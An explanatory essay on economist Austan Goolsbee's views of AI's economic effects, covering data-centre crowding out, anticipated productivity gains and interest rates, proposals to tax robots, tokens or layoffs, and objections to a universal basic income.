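The jobs at risk may be far from the trucking towns that self-driving vehicles would affect. AI that writes code or drafts legal documents threatens office work, which is concentrated in the prosperous cities that are also likely to adopt AI early. Those cities would then get more of both the benefits and the displacement. This is an inference from the kinds of work involved, and the effects on jobs so far have been too small to provide much evidence for it.

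Data-centre construction has yet another geographic pattern. In February 2026 Goolsbee told reporters that employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, could not hire heating and air-conditioning technicians because data centres were hiring them all, according to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026). By September he was hearing from firms across his district that had scaled back their own plans because construction workers had become too expensive. Economists call this crowding out, and it can lead a Midwestern manufacturer to give up a factory extension because of AI even if neither it nor its competitors use AI.

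The chapter did not anticipate this cost, which arrives well before most of the benefits. Some people in town gain, since the technician whom nobody else can afford is presumably earning more. According to Axios, Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed to higher prices for chips, software, electricity and water as well as construction labour. Carollo and colleagues found the overall effect large enough to raise headline inflation.

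### Spending the gains before they arrive

More recently, Goolsbee has argued that an expected rise in productivity can do harm before it happens. He gave the Chicago Council the example of someone who learns of a big pay increase due in two years and starts spending the money now. If a whole country does this, demand rises before the extra output exists to meet it. High share prices also lead companies to build data centres, which adds to demand. The slower AI spreads, the longer the gap between demand and output can last. Slow diffusion, which mostly protected people in the chapter's account, can therefore raise their cost of living when expectations are high.

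*The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* sets out a model behind the argument Goolsbee had presented in May 2026 at a conference at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The model has households, firms and a central bank, and its wages and prices adjust slowly. The central bank starts from the natural rate of interest, which balances saving and investment without overheating the economy. It sets its own rate higher than that if inflation is above target or output is above what the economy can sustain, and lower if either is below.

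Suppose productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years. If the faster growth surprises people every year, they have no reason to spend early, so the natural rate does not change. Costs and inflation fall, and the central bank can cut its rate by about 0.75 percentage points. If everyone foresees all ten years of faster growth, inflation still falls by about as much, because firms expect lower costs and set prices accordingly. But households now want to spend their future income early, so the natural rate rises, and the central bank has to set its rate about 0.5 percentage points higher than usual to restrain spending.

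| Ten years of faster productivity growth | Natural rate | Inflation | Central bank's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise every year | Unchanged | Falls | About 0.75 points lower |
| Foreseen, and the bank follows the natural rate | Rises | Falls | About 0.5 points higher |
| Foreseen, and the bank ignores the natural rate | Rises | Rises for about five years, then falls | Higher still |

The two main cases differ by 1.25 points. Inflation and output are much the same in both, so nearly all of the difference comes from the natural rate. The overheating appears only in the last row of the table, where the bank waits for inflation before acting and eventually has to raise its rate further.

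The St. Louis Fed published a different model, by Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, in which people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. The news alone raises output growth and inflation. This model is closer than the Chicago simulation to the situation Goolsbee describes, in which the spending comes before the productivity gains, because the faster growth in the Chicago simulation begins immediately.

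Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who shared the panel with Goolsbee, doubted that people spend much of their expected wealth in practice. He suggested that habit keeps consumers from changing their spending abruptly, and that many live from one payday to the next and can't borrow against future income. The Chicago Fed researchers added both features to the model, with about a third of consumers unable to save or borrow, and the direction of the results didn't change. This was true even when they raised that share to 99 percent, because the few households that can save still determine the natural rate.

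This answers the objection about direction, but Waller also questioned the size of the effect, which could be too small to matter for interest rates. The Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) offers a stronger reply. It found that business investment posed a bigger inflation risk than consumers' new wealth. Even if Waller is right about consumers, investment can still push up prices, for example when a company hires so many electricians that their wages rise. The basic Chicago model leaves out investment, though the researchers say that adding capital does not change the direction of the effect.

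Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, had argued for the opposite policy. He thought AI would let the economy produce more without inflation, so the Fed should keep rates low, as Alan Greenspan did in the mid-1990s. Dudley (2026), a critic of this case, writes in *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates* that Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the Fed to cut rates before the gains arrived.

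Warsh and Goolsbee both cite the 1990s in support of their views. Greenspan detected the productivity boom around 1996, before it showed up in the data, and rightly held off raising rates. By 1999 the boom was widely known and share prices had soared, and the Fed then raised rates six times in less than a year. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) judged that businesses now take AI's gains for granted even more than they did the internet's. Goolsbee told the Chicago Council that the gains so far had been a surprise but that further gains were the most widely expected "of our lifetimes". Warsh therefore had a case for lower rates in the recent past, but Goolsbee has the better case now. Their disagreement had narrowed in practice by late August, when Warsh called inflation the Fed's sharpest focus.

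Goolsbee's concern grew over the autumn. In September he still thought consumer spending, not data centres, had kept the economy stable. He said the data-centre boom was mostly crowding out other sectors rather than overheating the whole economy, and that he would be more nervous if it began to raise the price of services. In October he warned of "spillover" from AI price spikes into unrelated parts of the economy (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed’s Goolsbee says*).

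On 19 November Goolsbee said that AI investment was indirectly contributing to rising service prices, and called inflation "borderline disturbingly high", according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*. The AI company Anthropic held its record-setting share offering the same day. "If you hand people a trillion dollars of wealth, they're going to spend it," he told an audience in Indiana (Schneider, 2026, *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge*). Tariffs and the war in the Middle East were also raising prices. If the Fed raised rates in response, data centres, houses and factories would all become more expensive to finance. Goolsbee's case for higher rates rests on inflation, and he has not proposed them as a way to slow AI or protect the jobs it might replace.

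## Taxing automation or slowing its adoption

Goolsbee does not seem to have taken a public position on taxing robots or AI, or on deliberately delaying their adoption. His one known remark is in the 2019 chapter, where he listed taxing robots, along with space colonies and a universal basic income, among the "heterodox policy ideas" of public figures who feared for jobs. Mainstream economists do not usually mean "heterodox" as praise, but he gave no argument against the tax. He did argue against basic income at some length, and the other policies he discussed were antitrust, privacy rules and limits on price discrimination.

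Goolsbee was probably sceptical of a robot tax, but this is an inference from his other views. He wrote that higher productivity "makes us rich" and that productivity growth had been too slow for a decade or more, so a tax on productive machines would worsen a problem he cared about. He also expected cost, inertia and poor fit to slow adoption without a tax, and he thought the economy could manage displacement spread over many years. On this view, a robot tax would reduce output to achieve a delay that would happen anyway.

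The last two of those beliefs count against a tax only while adoption is slow. If drivers lose their jobs in two years instead of fifteen, Goolsbee's own reasoning implies that delay would be valuable, and his point about productivity shows only that delay has a drawback. Someone who agreed with the whole chapter could consistently support a tax that took effect when layoffs passed some threshold.

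### Goolsbee's research on taxing technology

His research on other technologies suggests what might worry him about such a tax. When a tax prevents purchases that were worth making, economists call the lost value deadweight loss. In a 2006 study of broadband, Goolsbee argued that taxing a new technology can cause a far larger loss than usual, because the tax can stop suppliers from entering a market.

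Suppose 1,000 households in a town would buy broadband at $40 a month, and a $4 tax leads 100 of them to go without. Those 100 valued the service at between $40 and $44, so together they lose about $200 a month, while the government collects $3,600 from the rest. But a network costs about as much to build for 900 customers as for 1,000. If the company needs 950 to cover that cost, it won't build the network. Every household then loses the service, including those that would have paid $80, and the tax raises nothing.

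The broadband calculation applies only partly to AI. Developing a model is expensive, but once it exists a company can sell it over the internet to every town at once, so a modest tax is unlikely to cut off a particular place. Self-driving taxis are closer to broadband, because each new city needs vehicles, depots and staff before service can start. A tax on them would do the most harm in small or poor towns where the service would barely be profitable, which are the places Goolsbee already expected to get AI last. The broadband calculation also largely leaves out displaced workers, such as taxi drivers in those towns, who would benefit if the tax kept the company away.

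Goolsbee's *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1997, published in a journal in 1998) measured how US investment subsidies affected equipment prices. A 10 percent investment tax credit raised prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, so about a third to two-thirds of the subsidy went to equipment makers and their workers, whose wages also rose. The effect lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs, little competition from imports, or many buyers who could use the subsidy.

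The estimate is disputed. *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) found that the incentives tended to coincide with changes in equipment makers' costs, and that the link between incentives and prices disappeared after controlling for those costs. Using revised data and adding later years also shrinks the estimate.

If Goolsbee's estimate is right and also holds in reverse, a 10 percent tax on equipment would lead makers to cut their prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, and buyers would pay only about 3 to 6.5 percent more. The tax would raise money, much of it from the makers, but it would slow adoption less than if buyers paid the full 10 percent. Data-centre hardware currently fits the conditions for the estimate well, since Carollo and colleagues found that prices had climbed for direct inputs such as memory chips. The estimate is a poorer guide to ordinary software, because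 a developer can supply another copy at almost no cost.

The same result weakens the case for subsidising AI equipment. If a large part of a tax break goes into higher chip prices, withdrawing it would reduce investment by less than the size of the break implies. Goolsbee has not drawn this conclusion about AI, but it follows from his figures more directly than any conclusion about robot taxes.

### Why automation might be too fast

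The economic model that most directly challenges Goolsbee's apparent view shares his premise that the adjustment burden depends on speed. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) assumed that displaced workers are slow to move into new occupations and can't borrow much in the meantime. They concluded that firms automate too quickly, even from the standpoint of a government with no interest in reducing inequality.

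A bookkeeper earning $50,000 might lose her job to software, live on $20,000 for a year while she retrains, and then find work at $45,000. If she could borrow against her future salary, she could spread the loss over many years. Without a loan, she has to cut her spending by more than half at once, so an extra dollar this year is worth far more to her than a dollar in three years. Her employer weighs costs and profits using the market interest rate, which makes the two dollars worth nearly the same. It has no reason to delay automating her job, even though a delay would cost it little and help her a lot.

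A tax on automation leads firms to delay automating. In theory, the government could combine it with help for workers changing occupations and make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. The tax would be unnecessary if the government could send displaced workers enough money at the right time, but Beraja and Zorzi thought this unlikely in practice, partly because the taxes needed to fund the payments would themselves do harm.

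They then fitted a fuller model, with unemployment benefits and progressive income taxes, to US data that included wages by occupation since 1980. Without a tax, half of the automation in the model took 16 years. The best policy lengthened that to 22 years with a tax that began at about 5 percent, rose to 7 percent over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25.

Overall welfare rose by only 0.20 percent. Workers in automated occupations gained the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, or $320 a year for someone who spends $40,000, while other workers lost 0.19 percent and new generations lost 0.08 percent. Dartmouth's *Study*, a university news article about an earlier draft, reported that the researchers wanted to halve the pace of automation and estimated the welfare gain at 4 percent, twenty times the published figure.

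A half-life of 16 years is a slower transition than Goolsbee's 15-year case for the drivers, yet a tax is still beneficial in Beraja and Zorzi's model. Goolsbee's point that cost and inertia naturally slow adoption doesn't rebut their argument, because they fitted the model to decades in which both were already slowing firms down. The two views are closer on the size of the effect, since Goolsbee said it would be small for the whole economy and the model's gain is only 0.20 percent. They differ on whether a small overall effect settles the matter for the people displaced.

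Summers favoured the usual alternative to a robot tax, which is to allow automation and compensate the workers who lose from it. Beraja and Zorzi estimated that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 for the average worker whose job is automated to help as much as the tax does. The total would be orders of magnitude more than the United States budgets for trade adjustment assistance, which is a good objection to proposals for compensation that don't explain who would vote for it.

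Other economists justify a tax by its effect on inequality. Kellogg Insight's *How a “Robot Tax” Could Reduce Income Inequality* (2017) describes early work by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, who favour taxing robots while workers trained for the old jobs are still in the labour force. Their key assumption is that those workers chose their occupations before they knew about the robots and can't easily switch. Younger people can choose with full knowledge, so the best tax falls to zero as the older workers retire. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also find that a government concerned about inequality should tax robots, but only a little.

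In both of these models automation is efficient, and the government accepts some lost output in return for a fairer distribution. Goolsbee could accept the mathematics and still object that too much output is lost. That objection is harder to make against Beraja and Zorzi's model, in which automation proceeds at an inefficient pace without a tax.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason for a tax. Displaced workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on companies other than their former employer. If ten equal firms share a market, a firm whose automation destroys $100 of demand loses only $10. The ideal tax charges it the other $90. In general, if each automated task removes ℓ of demand and there are N firms, the tax per task is ℓ(1 − 1/N), so a monopolist would pay nothing. The argument doesn't depend on borrowing limits, but it does require that the lost spending be large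 and not replaced by spending elsewhere. Total employment has historically been stable, which is a reason to doubt that the effect has been strong so far.

The mobility of higher-skill workers reassured Goolsbee, but *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that it can be a reason for a tax. Taxing AI becomes optimal, according to the paper, once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

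Work by Acemoglu, Manera and Pascual Restrepo also challenges his belief that automation makes a country rich. They argued in 2020 that the last tasks a firm automates add little to productivity but still displace workers. A self-service till that is barely cheaper than a cashier is a plausible example. They blamed the tax code for pushing firms to automate such tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives the latest effective US tax rates as 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. The labour figure includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, which many workers would regard as pay, so the true gap may be smaller, though still large.

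Acemoglu and his colleagues would prefer to correct the taxes on labour and capital directly. They recommended a separate automation tax only if full reform proved impossible. In that case, more modest changes could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. Beraja and Zorzi likewise wrote that their result does not require a net tax on automation, since a government could temporarily reduce its subsidies instead.

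### The proposals of 2026

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorted the options for taxing AI by who would pay, from data-centre operators and chip importers to employers. One motive for such taxes is to protect the federal budget if AI replaces workers, since about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Another is to make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours. In August 2026, for example, Senator Ron Wyden proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centres and adding an excise tax to help the communities and workers affected. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complained that people were debating which tax to adopt before they had settled what it was for.

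The aim of a tax matters because one that raises money well may do little to slow displacement. *Future tax policy*, by Korinek and Lee Lockwood, distinguishes between taxing AI services that people consume and taxing AI that firms use to produce other things. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription works like a sales tax and doesn't interfere with production. A tax meant to protect jobs has to fall on the AI that firms use, where it reduces output the most.

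The proposal closest to Gates's is a tax on tokens. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has proposed a bill to create one, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at Chicago Booth, argued for a token tax in September 2026 in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. Like Gates, Rajan wants the tax to offset the payroll taxes that firms pay on workers but not on AI. His tax would start low, to avoid impeding adoption, and rise as governments learned from experience.

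Rajan would pair the token tax with a tax credit for firms that train workers. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another company. The government could also let firms use the credit only against their token tax, which would give the heaviest users of AI the most reason to retrain people.

Rajan describes adoption much as Goolsbee does. In May 2026 only 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in any business function, and many large companies were running pilots while they waited to see what AI would cost. But Rajan expects competition to eventually force these companies to adopt it more fully, and he wants the tax in place before then.

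A low token tax would delay adoption very little. If token prices fell in line with the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Carollo and colleagues cite, a 10 percent tax would delay the decline by about a month, and a 50 percent tax by less than five months. Prices may fall more slowly, particularly while chips are scarce, which would lengthen the delay. Even so, Rajan's tax is better understood as a way to raise money and remove a bias against workers than as a way to slow adoption.

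The practical difficulty, as in 2017, is deciding what to tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports the objection as a question, "What counts as one robot?" Tokens look easier to count, since AI companies already bill for them, but each company divides text differently and could make its tokens longer to reduce its tax. The tax on a token would also be the same whether it helps a nurse treat more patients or replaces a clerk. *The AI Layoff Trap* concedes that authorities would have to observe how much each firm automates, though records of AI purchases may be making that easier.

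Taxing layoffs avoids the need to define a robot, and Ramzanali's list includes such a tax. Beraja and Zorzi suggest a similar measure, severance pay or higher payroll taxes after layoffs caused by automation. But someone would then have to determine the cause of each layoff. Firms could also avoid the charge by not replacing people who leave, which would be a large loophole with layoffs low and hiring weak in 2026. Taxing layoffs also makes hiring riskier.

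Opponents of robot taxes also expect a country that acts alone to lose automation to countries that tax it less. Bogenschneider, in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, describes this argument as common among researchers. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* similarly argues that taxing computing power would weaken American competitiveness. Rajan admits that payments to foreign AI providers are harder to trace, but does not think the problem is insoluble.

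The difficulty of taxing automation in only one country depends on the type of work. A law firm can buy its AI from a data centre almost anywhere, and a factory that exports will lose orders if only its own country taxes robots. But a driverless taxi serving Las Vegas has to operate there. This probably helps explain why Nevada has an excise tax on autonomous vehicles used by transportation companies, and why Geneva's parliament proposed taxing automated tills. South Korea instead reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, which avoided the need to design a new tax.

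The best reply to all these proposals is that existing taxes are enough. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Government that AI was unlikely to displace so many workers so quickly that the country couldn't cope, and that governments can already tax whatever income and consumption it generates. This answers the worry about revenue if governments are willing to tax profits more as wages shrink. It does not help the bookkeeper who can't get a loan, and his claim about displacement depends on the same forecast of slow change as Goolsbee's.

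Reducing the tax advantages of automation looks like a better first step than a robot tax. It requires no official definition of a robot, and it would help even if displacement turned out to be mild. Neither this change nor a robot tax of the size these models recommend would stop a rapid wave of displacement.

### Basic income if nothing slows adoption

Goolsbee also considered the possibility that his arguments were wrong, that nothing would slow adoption and that mass displacement of workers would quickly follow. People who expect this often favor a universal basic income, which pays everyone a minimum whether or not they work. Goolsbee had three objections to it.

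One of Goolsbee's objections to a basic income was that some people work only because they have to, so it would lead many low-wage workers to leave the labour force. He limited this objection to "a world like the one we are in now" and granted that separating income from work might be an advantage if AI had already caused high unemployment. The objection is therefore weak in the scenario he had just asked readers to imagine.

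He also argued that a basic income takes money from the very poor unless the total budget grows. To illustrate, he wrote that $50 billion could give the poorest or sickest 25 million people $25,000 each, or 100 million people $5,000 each. The correct amounts are $2,000 and $500, but the error doesn't affect his argument, because four times as many people would still share the same money. Giving all 100 million people $2,000 each would cost $200 billion.

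His remaining objection was that a basic income could not replace the existing safety net. Rich societies provide medical care and food directly because they are unwilling to turn injured people away from hospitals or let children go hungry. Some people would waste the cash and then need help anyway, and Goolsbee doubted that voters would be willing to refuse them. This objection is the most durable of the three because it would hold at any level of unemployment, but it applies only to plans that abolish other benefits. A government could pay a basic income and still keep its hospitals open to everyone, though that would cost more.

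Goolsbee did not ask whether the government should slow adoption in that scenario.
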